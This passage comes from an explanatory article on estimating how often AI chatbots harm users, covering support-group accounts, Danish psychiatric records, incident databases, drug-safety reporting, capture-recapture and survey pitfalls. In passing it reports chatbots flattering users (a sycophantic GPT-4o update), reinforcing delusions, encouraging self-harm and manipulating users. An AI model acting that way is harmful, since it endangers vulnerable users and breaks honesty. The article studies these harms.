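| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

The gap is 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues point out that people who lack insight are less able to report it, and that relatives may write in mainly about severe or conspicuous cases. The form's wording probably contributed too. It included a direct question for relatives and friends about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, then listed isolation again among the harms they could tick. It had no question for them about earlier diagnoses, and few mentioned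 one. The overall figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness is therefore almost certainly too low, even for this group.

The totals also depend on who wrote in. Isolation appears in 57% of all the accounts, but if relatives and friends had supplied a fifth of them instead of about half, the figure would have been 41%.

Only 86 accounts gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of these dates fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic (too ready to agree with and flatter users), but add that growing use of chatbots may explain the cluster. The collection period is another possible explanation, because the events of that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds when the form opened in August, and anyone whose harm began in December had only a few weeks to recognise and report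 it.

### What clinicians write down

Hospital records can include patients who never found a support group. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, at Aarhus University in Denmark, looked for mentions of chatbots in the records of nearly 54,000 patients of a regional psychiatric service that covers about 1.4 million people. The records ran from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. It had apparently worsened delusions in 11 of them, and contributed to suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and to an eating disorder in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand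 their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, and dividing it by 126 gives 30%. Neither is the share of chatbot-using psychiatric patients who come to harm. The 54,000 include people who never used a chatbot and some the service treated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 126 are patients whose chatbot use came up in conversation and seemed to a clinician worth recording, which is more likely when it has caused problems.

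For a case to appear among the 38, the patient had to mention the chatbot, the clinician had to record it, and the note had to contain one of the search terms. Suppose patients mentioned half of all harmful use, clinicians wrote down half of what they heard, and the search found four fifths of those notes. The study would then have found one case in five, and the true number would be 190. Nobody knows the real fractions. Petrova notes that clinicians in this service don't routinely ask about chatbots. A search for "ChatGPT" also misses a patient who talked to Gemini. The count could also be too high, because some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated anyway.

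The number of such notes rose over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes, but calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". Both claims are plausible, but the records can't show how many cases go unrecorded. If a service asked every new patient about chatbots, its count would at least not depend on who raises the subject.

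Surveys of clinicians count the clinicians who have seen a case rather than the patients affected. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* covers 97 volunteers from a professional society in early 2026. Of the 93 who answered the question, 31 had treated a case in which AI influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. If each clinician had seen 400 patients, about a third of clinicians would have seen a case even if only one patient in 1,000 were affected. The published summary also describes the figure too broadly, as the share of professionals who have encountered patients using AI for mental health purposes, which patients can do without any change in their beliefs or symptoms.

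### How news stories become incidents

Incident databases depend mostly on journalists. Members of the public submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to come across one.

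The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes stories from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

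Neither database is likely to contain a harm that no journalist covered. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 incidents with company filings, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The databases are also likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of dependency, which rarely produces a single event that someone could report.

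Repeated news coverage can also inflate a count. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and according to its documentation, later articles are likely to become a separate event. A suicide reported when it happens, when the family sues and when the company settles could therefore be counted three times.

Some entries cover studies rather than events, and each adds one to the total, as a single death would. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) covers the Aarhus study, which the monitor classifies as an incident. Its AI-generated summary mentions the 54,000 patients but leaves out the 38. Another entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, covers press reports about an analysis of chat logs from 19 people.

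Human editors face similar difficulties. The AI Incident Database has one entry for "large-scale" mental health crises linked to ChatGPT alongside entries for individual deaths. One of these, *Incident 1190*, is dated to the day in August 2025 when a newspaper published a mother's essay about her daughter's suicide, which had happened earlier that year. The editors explain this choice in a note, but a researcher who charted incidents by month would partly be charting publication dates.

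Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, their software found 12 matching entries for 2025, only six of which described individual people, and put the number of harms between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these harms came from two entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

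Even a clean count can rise because journalists report more, because more people use chatbots, or because each use has become more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn researchers against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a defensible denominator.

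### How drug regulators use volunteered reports

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Patients, doctors and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps them in a database called FAERS. The FDA cautions that it does not hear of every side effect, that publicity and a drug's time on the market influence reporting, and that a patient and a manufacturer sometimes report the same case. Reports do not require proof that the drug was responsible. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* therefore says that the reports cannot be used to estimate incidence, the rate at which new cases occur.

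As with forum posts, reports may surge only because people have become more willing to make them. If a television programme about a rash raises the share of affected patients who report it from 2% to 20%, the regulator receives ten times as many reports even if the rash is no more common. Reports have jumped after some official safety warnings but not after most, so regulators can't apply a standard correction for publicity.

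Regulators can compare reports with one another. If 5% of the reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the fivefold difference is a signal, and regulators can find it without knowing how many people took the drug. If patients report only one side effect in fifty, but do so equally for every drug and every kind of side effect, the underreporting cancels out. It does not cancel out if a news story linking this drug to liver damage makes patients more likely to report it. Even a real fivefold difference does not show whether a patient's risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. To find that out, researchers need to follow a group of people known to have taken the drug.

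A similar comparison between chatbots would need an organization that received many complaints of all kinds about many products. The Human Line Project asks specifically about harm, and 126 of its 185 accounts concern ChatGPT, compared with 15 for Character.AI and eight for Gemini. Legal reporting requirements do little to provide such data. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed requirements to report AI incidents. The California law and the New York law, which takes effect in 2027, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system, so neither would require a report of one user's delusion.

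### When a count gives a lower bound

Volunteered reports cannot give a rate, but a count of verified cases can give a minimum for the true number. Every case must meet the definition, each person must be counted only once, and everyone must belong to the stated population and period. If the claim is that AI caused the harm, someone must also have established that it did so in each case. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot caused only about 50 of 200 hospital admissions, so a count of all 200, even if perfectly verified, would have been about four times the number of people it harmed.

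The Aarhus study comes closest to meeting these conditions. If its researchers judged all 38 cases correctly, at least 0.07% of the patients came to some harm through chatbots during the period. The Human Line Project's 102 accounts of delusions don't establish even a minimum number of people affected, because nobody verified the diagnoses. The group also removed names before sharing the data, so Morrin and colleagues could easily have missed that two accounts, such as a mother's and a son's, described the same episode.

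Mengesha and colleagues are less concerned about verification. They argue that underreporting is so severe that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. They may well be right about total harm, but their argument depends on how much goes unreported, and a count of 77 that falls to three on inspection does not support it. A lower bound based on a handful of individual cases in the databases can also be too low to be very useful. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million American conversations in 2025.

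Adding counts from several sources can overstate the total, because the same people may appear in more than one. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, refer to 35 "clinical cases" that are actually publications, including the Aarhus study with its 38 patients, a review of 36 cases from the media, and a conceptual article. Unless someone matches individuals across sources, the best minimum from several verified lists is the number of people on the longest one.

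### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

When researchers can match individuals across two lists, the overlap helps them estimate how many cases both lists missed. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to patients.

Suppose a support group knows of 200 people whom chatbots have harmed, hospitals know of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The support group therefore knows of 30 of the hospitals' 150 cases, or 20%. If it also knows of 20% of all cases, its 200 people imply a total of 1,000. In general, with n₁ people on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both,

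estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists contain 320 different people, so by this estimate another 680 are on neither. The result depends heavily on m. In each row of this table the true total is 1,000, but something has changed the overlap:

| Situation | People found on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 30 | 1,000 |
| The support group urges its members to go to hospital | 60 | 500 |
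| Patients in hospital rarely fill in the group's form | 15 | 2,000 |
| Missing names hide a third of the matches | 20 | 1,500 |

People also differ in how likely they are to appear on any list. Someone with an attentive family may well be on both lists, while someone who lives alone may well be on neither. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. False reports make it too high. If 50 of the support group's 200 cases were not real, they would not match any of the hospitals' genuine cases, and the correct estimate would be 150 × 150 / 30, or 750. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to lists with errors of this kind.

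The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would make a poor pair of lists. Mengesha and colleagues think that they draw largely on the same news sources, so a case in one is especially likely to be in the other. The formula also cannot account for cases that no journalist would ever cover, because they have no chance of appearing in either list. At best, the result would estimate the number of newsworthy cases.

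Researchers have used more complex versions of the method in settings where a census is impossible. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of deaths on that route. A main concern is that the database may list only the first few sources to report each incident. The sources would then appear to overlap less than they did, and the simple formula would overestimate the total.

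A serious attempt for chatbots would need two lists that cover the same country and period, use the same definition of a case, and do not get their cases from each other. The lists would also need enough identifying information to match people, and enough people in common for the estimate to be stable. A third list would help researchers detect dependence between the other two. The existing lists fall far short of these requirements. The Human Line Project's usable accounts include 26 from the whole of Europe, and the Aarhus researchers found 38 patients in one region of Denmark. Quite possibly nobody is on both lists, in which case the formula would require dividing by zero.

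## Surveys of adults

Surveys can estimate the share of users who report a harm because they also record how many people report none. Forum posts and volunteered reports lack this denominator. If researchers question 1,000 chatbot users and 30 report a harm, the rate in the sample is 3%. Whether 3% is a good estimate for all users depends on how the researchers found those 1,000 people and what they asked, and the main surveys of adults differ on both points.

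*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about experiences of harm in the second and latest wave of *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in many countries about AI, published its results in *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*. Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed young Americans for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*.

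| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Sample | What the items measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults | 22–28 June 2026 | Probability panel | Belief about other people |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK adults | 25 October–24 November 2024 | Probability panel | Exposure |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 2,088 people worldwide, in two groups | Not given | "Semi-representative" | Observation of other people |
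| Buck and Maheux | 846 US users of generative AI aged 18–25 | July 2025 | Opt-in | Belief and exposure |

A probability panel is a standing group of people that a polling organisation has recruited at random. Pew, for example, recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Buck and Maheux instead used Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and offered $4 for about half an hour.

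### Belief, exposure and harm

Pew asked whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. For loneliness, 39% of adults said hurt, 19% said help, 14% said neither, and 27% were not sure. The balance was similar for depression (36% hurt, 17% help) and closer for stress (29% and 22%). The sample is good, but respondents were giving opinions about other people. Many had no experience with chatbots themselves, since only 49% of American adults had ever used one, according to another Pew survey described in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). A few widely reported lawsuits could raise the share of adults who say hurt even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

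The British survey asked people about their own experience of four kinds of online harm that "may have been AI-generated". False information was the most common (61%), followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfakes (58%) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). 67% had experienced at least one of these a few times. The published results give no time period for these experiences. For each kind of harm, at least 20% were unsure whether what they saw was AI-generated.

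Survey respondents can truthfully report an experience of fraud whether they deleted a scam email, which is exposure, or lost their savings to one, which is realised harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the survey results "exposure to AI-generated harms", but Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* made the stronger claim that most of the public had "experienced an AI-related harm". Questions about being the target of abuse come closer to measuring realised harm and give lower figures. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy et al., 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 14.1% of respondents reported abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images of them.

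Buck and Maheux asked how strongly people agreed with 16 statements about AI, and counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as agreement. The statements did not specify a time period. Agreement was lowest for "AI is being used by others to harm me" (50 of the 846 users, or 5.9%). It was highest for the view that AI is essentially a way for powerful people "to control the world" (163, or 19.3%), which is as much a political opinion as a symptom. For "AI interacts with me in a special way because of who I am", 108 users (12.8%) agreed, but this is true of a chatbot that stores facts about its users.

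Other statements are closer to the cases in the news. Sixty users (7.1%) agreed that "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me". But their answers don't show whether they already held the belief, whether the chatbot strengthened it or whether they were harmed. Buck and Maheux say that their data do not show either harm or benefit, and that only a study following people over time could.

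None of these surveys measures realised harm, and adding a good question about it would not be enough. In the British survey, 7% of people, or about 246 respondents, had ever used a mental health chatbot. If 1% of such users had entered hospital as a result, the survey would have included only two or three of them. Estimating that 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 users of these chatbots, which would require a general survey of more than 20,000 adults. Surveys that large are expensive, which is one reason researchers use cheap opt-in samples to study rare experiences, even though those samples are least accurate for rare experiences.

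### Asking about someone you know

In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 13.7% of respondents had seen "reality-distorting effects" from AI in a close friend or partner. When the question also covered relatives, colleagues, acquaintances and online contacts, nearly 60% knew someone who had described or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot.

Figures like these are always higher than the prevalence, because each respondent answers for many people. If a share p of the population is affected and a respondent would know about the experiences of k people, then, assuming that cases are spread evenly,

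share who know at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For 60% of respondents to know someone affected, the prevalence must be 0.9% if k is 100 and 8.8% if k is 10. For close friends and partners, k might be 5, so the 13.7% would imply a prevalence of about 3%. These estimates assume that every observation was correct and that respondents agreed on what a deeply concerning experience is. Counting online contacts makes k almost meaningless, since thousands of people can read the same post about one person's breakdown.

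Asking about "you or someone you know" is even worse, because it mixes first-hand and second-hand cases that researchers can't separate afterwards. It is better to ask respondents how many people they know who had a specific experience in a specific period. Suppose 1,000 respondents know 300 people each and report 1,500 cases in total. The estimated rate is then 1,500 out of 300,000, or 0.5%. The same person may be counted several times among the 1,500, but also among the 300,000, so duplicates have little effect on the estimate on average.

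Concealment is harder to deal with. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional ideas were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI (a correlation of 0.42). If friends and relatives know of only half the cases, the estimate will be half the true figure. But asking about acquaintances is the only way a survey can count people who have died or are too ill to answer.

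### Invented answers in opt-in samples

Anyone can join an opt-in platform, and each completed survey earns a small reward, so some people complete as many as they can without trying to answer truthfully. These people, whom pollsters call bogus respondents, tend to say yes to everything, perhaps because a yes often qualifies them for the rest of a survey.

Andrew Mercer of Pew tested how common bogus respondents are in online opt-in polls by asking questions to which the true answer is virtually always no (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026). Of 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024, 10% said that they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 6% that they used a social network that does not exist. In total,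 18% gave at least one of these answers.

Hardly anyone can truthfully say yes to such a question, so the share who say yes is a direct measure of its false-positive rate. Between 6% and 10% of this sample could therefore have said yes to a question about a rare AI harm even if nobody had suffered it.

Bogus answers in opt-in surveys are concentrated among people who say, often falsely, that they are young or Hispanic. Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter (2024) describe an earlier test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. They also checked a widely reported opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its probability panel, 3% agreed.

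Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter say that such surveys have also exaggerated how many people drink bleach. In May 2020, the CDC surveyed 502 American adults online and found that 4% had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves against Covid. That was about 20 people, but 4% of all American adults would be some ten million. Litman and colleagues later repeated the questions with extra checks on respondents. After removing people who were careless or agreed with everything, they found no evidence that anyone had swallowed cleaning products to prevent infection.

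Buck and Maheux's study is vulnerable to this error because it used an opt-in sample, its respondents were under 30, and few people should agree with its statements. Prolific verifies identities, and Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, so the false-positive rate is probably well below that of Mercer's sample. But if just 25 of the 846 users (3%) were bogus respondents who agreed with everything, they would account for half of the 50 who said that others were using AI to harm them.

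Respondents who said yes to everything would also distort the study's main comparison. Buck and Maheux used a screening questionnaire to divide users into 241 at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. These respondents would be placed in the elevated-risk group and would also agree with every statement about AI. In that group, 13.3% agreed that AI helps them learn how people are spying on them, compared with 3.3% of the low-risk group. Without 25 such respondents, the first figure would fall to 3.2% and the difference would disappear. The largest differences would remain. For the statement that AI has shown them how others are trying to control their actions, agreement in the elevated-risk group would fall from 25.3% to 16.7%, compared with 6.1% in the low-risk group. There is no evidence that 25 people answered this way, but a count of users who agreed with nearly all 16 statements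 would indicate how serious the problem could be.

Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents by measuring the share of remaining people who said yes to at least ten of 15 ordinary questions, which hardly anyone could do truthfully. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question, such as the one about the space station, cut this share from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service cut it to 2% but rejected nearly half of the sample. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records raised it to 12%, because many honest people refused to give their address.

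Trap questions have a particular drawback in research on delusions, because someone with psychosis may sincerely report an impossible experience. Removing everyone who claims to have been in space could remove some of the people the study is about.

Screening out bogus respondents can also make an estimate worse. Before screening, Mercer's respondents split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, which was close to the real result. After screening, Harris led by three to seven points. The honest respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had cancelled most of that error because they tended to claim they had voted for the winner.

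Probability panels avoid most of this problem because people can't enrol themselves. In an earlier Pew comparison that Mercer cites, 1% to 2% of panel members said yes to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 8% of opt-in respondents. Even 1% would be a serious error for a harm that affects one person in a thousand. The choice of sample matters less for common opinions. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* says that opt-in polls can give similar results to probability polls on questions such as approval of the president.

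### Answers written by AI

Software can now fill in surveys too. Westwood (2025) argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that this conflates three things: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that hold accounts on a survey platform and take part without human involvement. They say Westwood demonstrated only that an agent with a link can complete a survey, and that an agent with its own account would also have to build a credible history while the platform tracked its device and behaviour.

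The reply has five authors, one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, and the journal they submitted it to rejected it. But the best available count mostly supports them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses were probably machine-written, but about 16% of the remaining 400, which all came from one supplier, were suspect. Prolific also paid for this study and built the detection tool. The results suggest that most suppliers provided few machine-written responses in early 2026, but that a researcher who picked the wrong supplier could have received many.

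Participants who get help from a chatbot are more common than autonomous agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy paid online tasks. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), telling participants not to use AI had relatively little effect. Autonomous agents were sometimes easier to catch because they often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for humans.

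AI-written answers could raise or lower an estimate of harm. An agent trying to qualify for surveys might say yes to everything, like a bogus human respondent, while a chatbot answering as a typical adult might deny having delusions. In surveys about AI, the people who depend most on a chatbot may also be the most likely to let it answer the questions about dependence.

Probability panels also offer less incentive for fraud. Pew calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at a dollar a survey, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel, who has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month, could make about $22.

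### Why real cases go missing

Bogus respondents make rare harms look more common than they are. Other errors make harms look less common, because people who have been harmed may not take the survey, or may take it and say they weren't harmed.

Embarrassment affects even questions about ordinary AI use. Ling and Imas found that students reported using AI less than they said their peers did. The usual interpretation is that people are franker about others because they have nothing to admit, though students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. If people are reluctant to admit that a chatbot helped with an essay, they are probably more reluctant to admit being in a romantic relationship with one. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 32 users (3.8%) described an AI system as a romantic partner. If half of those with such a relationship denied it, the true figure would be 7.6%.

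Anonymity helps people report embarrassing experiences, and people generally admit more on a screen than to an interviewer. Buck and Maheux's survey had the advantage that Prolific passed them no names, while the British survey was at a small disadvantage because it reached 222 of its respondents by telephone. But a promise of anonymity does not help people who are ashamed to admit the experience even to themselves.

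Forgetting mostly affects experiences that were minor or frequent. A person who spent a week in hospital will remember it, but may not remember how many times a chatbot gave them bad medical advice last spring. Buck and Maheux asked people how many separate conversations they had on a typical day of use, and had to exclude those who didn't know or hadn't paid attention, which reduced the number of usable answers from 846 to 803. Memory errors can also inflate counts, because people often think a striking event happened more recently than it did. A question about the past 12 months therefore picks up some events from 18 months ago. Asking about a short period with a clear beginning, such as "since New Year", reduces both errors but finds fewer cases.

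The people worst affected are the least likely to take part. In the British survey, 62% of invited panel members responded. Suppose 1% of those invited were in a severe crisis connected with AI, and only 20% of them responded while others responded at the usual rate. They would make up 0.3% of respondents, so the survey would underestimate the prevalence of such crises by two thirds. Weighting is unlikely to correct this. Surveys of users' own experiences also cannot count suicides.

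A larger difficulty is that some harms prevent people from noticing them. Someone with a firm delusion does not recognise it as one, and will sincerely answer no when asked whether a chatbot has ever made them believe something false. This is probably one reason the Human Line Project heard about loss of insight mainly from friends and relatives. Manipulation is also hard to self-report, since it works best on people who don't realise it is happening. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 61.3% of users felt they had complete control or a lot of control over their conversations with chatbots, but a successfully manipulated user would also report feeling in control.

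Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments, why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful. This is weak evidence that harm is rare, because someone who received confident but wrong advice and has not yet become ill would probably also call it helpful.

Surveys miss other harms because the person never learns that AI was involved. The British survey asked people whether they had used general-purpose and mental health chatbots, but not whether AI had helped to decide on their loan or benefits, because they would probably find it difficult to say. Only 24% had heard of AI tools that judge whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of those that assess eligibility for benefits. A person wrongly refused a loan by such a tool has suffered a realised harm but could answer every survey question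 honestly without reporting it.

Surveys can partly avoid this problem by asking about events that people can report without judging their own state of mind. Respondents who don't believe they are deluded can still say whether they stopped taking a prescribed medicine, slept less than four hours a night, lost a job or fell out with their family. Researchers can then compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who use chatbots less. Respondents don't need to know what caused their troubles, but researchers still have to account for the possibility that people already in trouble turn to chatbots.

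### Hiding answers inside a count

When embarrassment is the main problem, researchers can use a list experiment, which hides each person's answer to the sensitive question. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have been to Canada". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have hidden a relationship with a chatbot from my partner". Respondents report only how many statements are true, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal whether the sensitive one is.

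Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should contribute equally to both averages. Any difference therefore comes from the sensitive statement:

estimated share = average count in the longer-list group − average count in the control group

If the control group averages 1.90 and the other group 1.95, about 5% of people have hidden such a relationship.

The cost is a large loss of precision, because the harmless statements add random variation that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and each harmless statement is true for half of them, independently of the others. The variance of the control group's counts is then 4 × 0.25, or 1. The sensitive statement adds 0.05 × 0.95, which makes the variance of the other group about 1.05. The standard error of the difference is

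√(1/1,000 + 1.05/1,000) ≈ 0.045

The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 9 percentage points either side of the estimate, from −4% to 14%. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give an interval of 4% to 6% if everyone answered honestly. The list experiment would need more than 80 times as many respondents to match that precision.

A direct question can be more accurate than a list experiment even if it misses half of the cases. If the true rate is 5%, the direct question would give 2.5% on average, so its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 2.5 percentage points. With 2,000 respondents, the list experiment has no bias but a typical error of 4.5 points, and it becomes more accurate than the direct question only above about 6,500 respondents. Using harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person, such as a preference for living in the city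 and a preference for living in the country, reduces the variation in answers and makes the list experiment somewhat more accurate.

List experiments are more useful for behaviour that is common and embarrassing. If 60% of workers admit to using AI when asked directly but 80% actually use it, the same design with 2,000 people gives an interval of about 71% to 89%, which is enough to show that direct questioning underestimates use.

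The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change how they count the others. Someone for whom all five statements are true would reveal the sensitive one by answering five, so they may answer four instead, which lowers the estimate. Careless respondents cause the opposite error. If they pick a number at random, they average 2 on a list of four (choosing from zero to four) and 2.5 on a list of five. If they make up 10% of the sample, they add 0.05 to the difference between the groups, so the experiment would estimate 5% even if nobody had hidden a relationship with a chatbot.

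## Exaggerated answers in surveys of adolescents

Some students invent answers to school questionnaires because they find it funny. They aren't paid, so they have no reason to say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for more surveys. In MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014), a 14-year-old from Ohio recalls that some students "would joke through the entire thing". Mischievous responders, as researchers call them, give extreme false answers to several questions, such as claiming to be seven feet tall, to have three children and to belong to a gang.

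Most research on teenagers who give joke answers looks at how they affect measured differences between groups, such as adopted and non-adopted teenagers. They usually have a smaller effect on estimates of prevalence among all teenagers.

### Adoptees who were not adopted

In the 1990s, the researchers behind Add Health, a large American study of adolescents, gave students a questionnaire at school, later interviewed many of them at home, and also questioned parents. One team used these data to compare adopted teenagers with others and published the differences in 2000. When team members later compared the school questionnaires with the home interviews, they found that some of the teenagers they had counted as adopted were not. According to Education Week (2014), this was true of 88 of 458, or 19%.

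A few of the 88 may have misunderstood the question, perhaps because a stepparent had brought them up. But *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents* (Fan, Miller and colleagues, 2002) reports that the false adoptees also appeared to give extreme answers about delinquent behaviour, which such a misunderstanding would not explain. It concludes that the published differences "may have been substantially overstated". According to MPR News, the differences in drug use, drinking and truancy were no longer significant without the false adoptees, and the paper that had reported them had to be retracted.

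The same team presented further evidence of invalid answers in Add Health in *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys* (Fan, Miller and colleagues, 2006). The most extreme result of any such check came from a question about artificial limbs. Education Week reports that 253 teenagers said they used one, and that interviewers who met them found that only two did. Very few teenagers have an artificial limb, so a tiny share of teenagers answering as a joke was enough to make 99% of the yes answers false.

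### Jokes, carelessness, misunderstanding and lies

Jokers read the questions and pick the funniest answers, while careless students tick boxes at random or straight down one column without reading the questions. Both add false reports of rare experiences. Jokers give outrageous answers throughout, but random ticks fall on dull answers as often as on outrageous ones.

Other students try to answer correctly but make mistakes. *Assessment of Factors Affecting the Validity of Self-Reported Health-Risk Behavior Among Adolescents* (Brener, Billy and Grady, 2003) reviews two decades of research on such errors. It describes a study in which people who had reported using a drug later denied ever using it. This happened more often with tranquillisers and barbiturates than with marijuana and cocaine, probably because respondents were less sure what counted as a tranquilliser.

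A student who tells an ordinary lie has a purpose, such as hiding drug use to avoid punishment or claiming it to gain status among friends. Brener and colleagues treat both kinds of lie as reactions to the survey setting, which researchers can partly change by offering more privacy. A student who lies for status will probably exaggerate drinking and sex but has no reason to claim to be blind.

### Screening by rare answers

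The term "mischievous responder" dates from a 2011 paper by Joseph Robinson (who later published as Robinson-Cimpian and then Cimpian) and Dorothy Espelage. They had compared lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender students with others, and a reviewer asked how they knew that the students were really gay. They could not ask parents, because that could expose students who had not told their families, so they looked at answers that should be unrelated to sexuality. Of the students who said they were transgender, 41% also said they were extremely tall or extremely short.

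*Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) developed this idea into a general procedure and applied it to 11,829 high school students in Wisconsin. The researcher first chooses screener items. Each must have an answer that is rare, might amuse a joker, and is unrelated to the groups being compared. Robinson-Cimpian used ten items, whose rare answers included being blind and being exceptionally tall.

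The researcher then scores each student by the number of rare answers they gave, checks whether high scores are more common in one group than in the other, and re-estimates the difference between the groups with the highest scorers removed or given less weight. If the estimate barely changes, jokers of this kind are not responsible for it. If the difference mostly disappears, the original finding depended on a small number of very odd questionnaires. The procedure requires no new data, so researchers can apply it to finished surveys.

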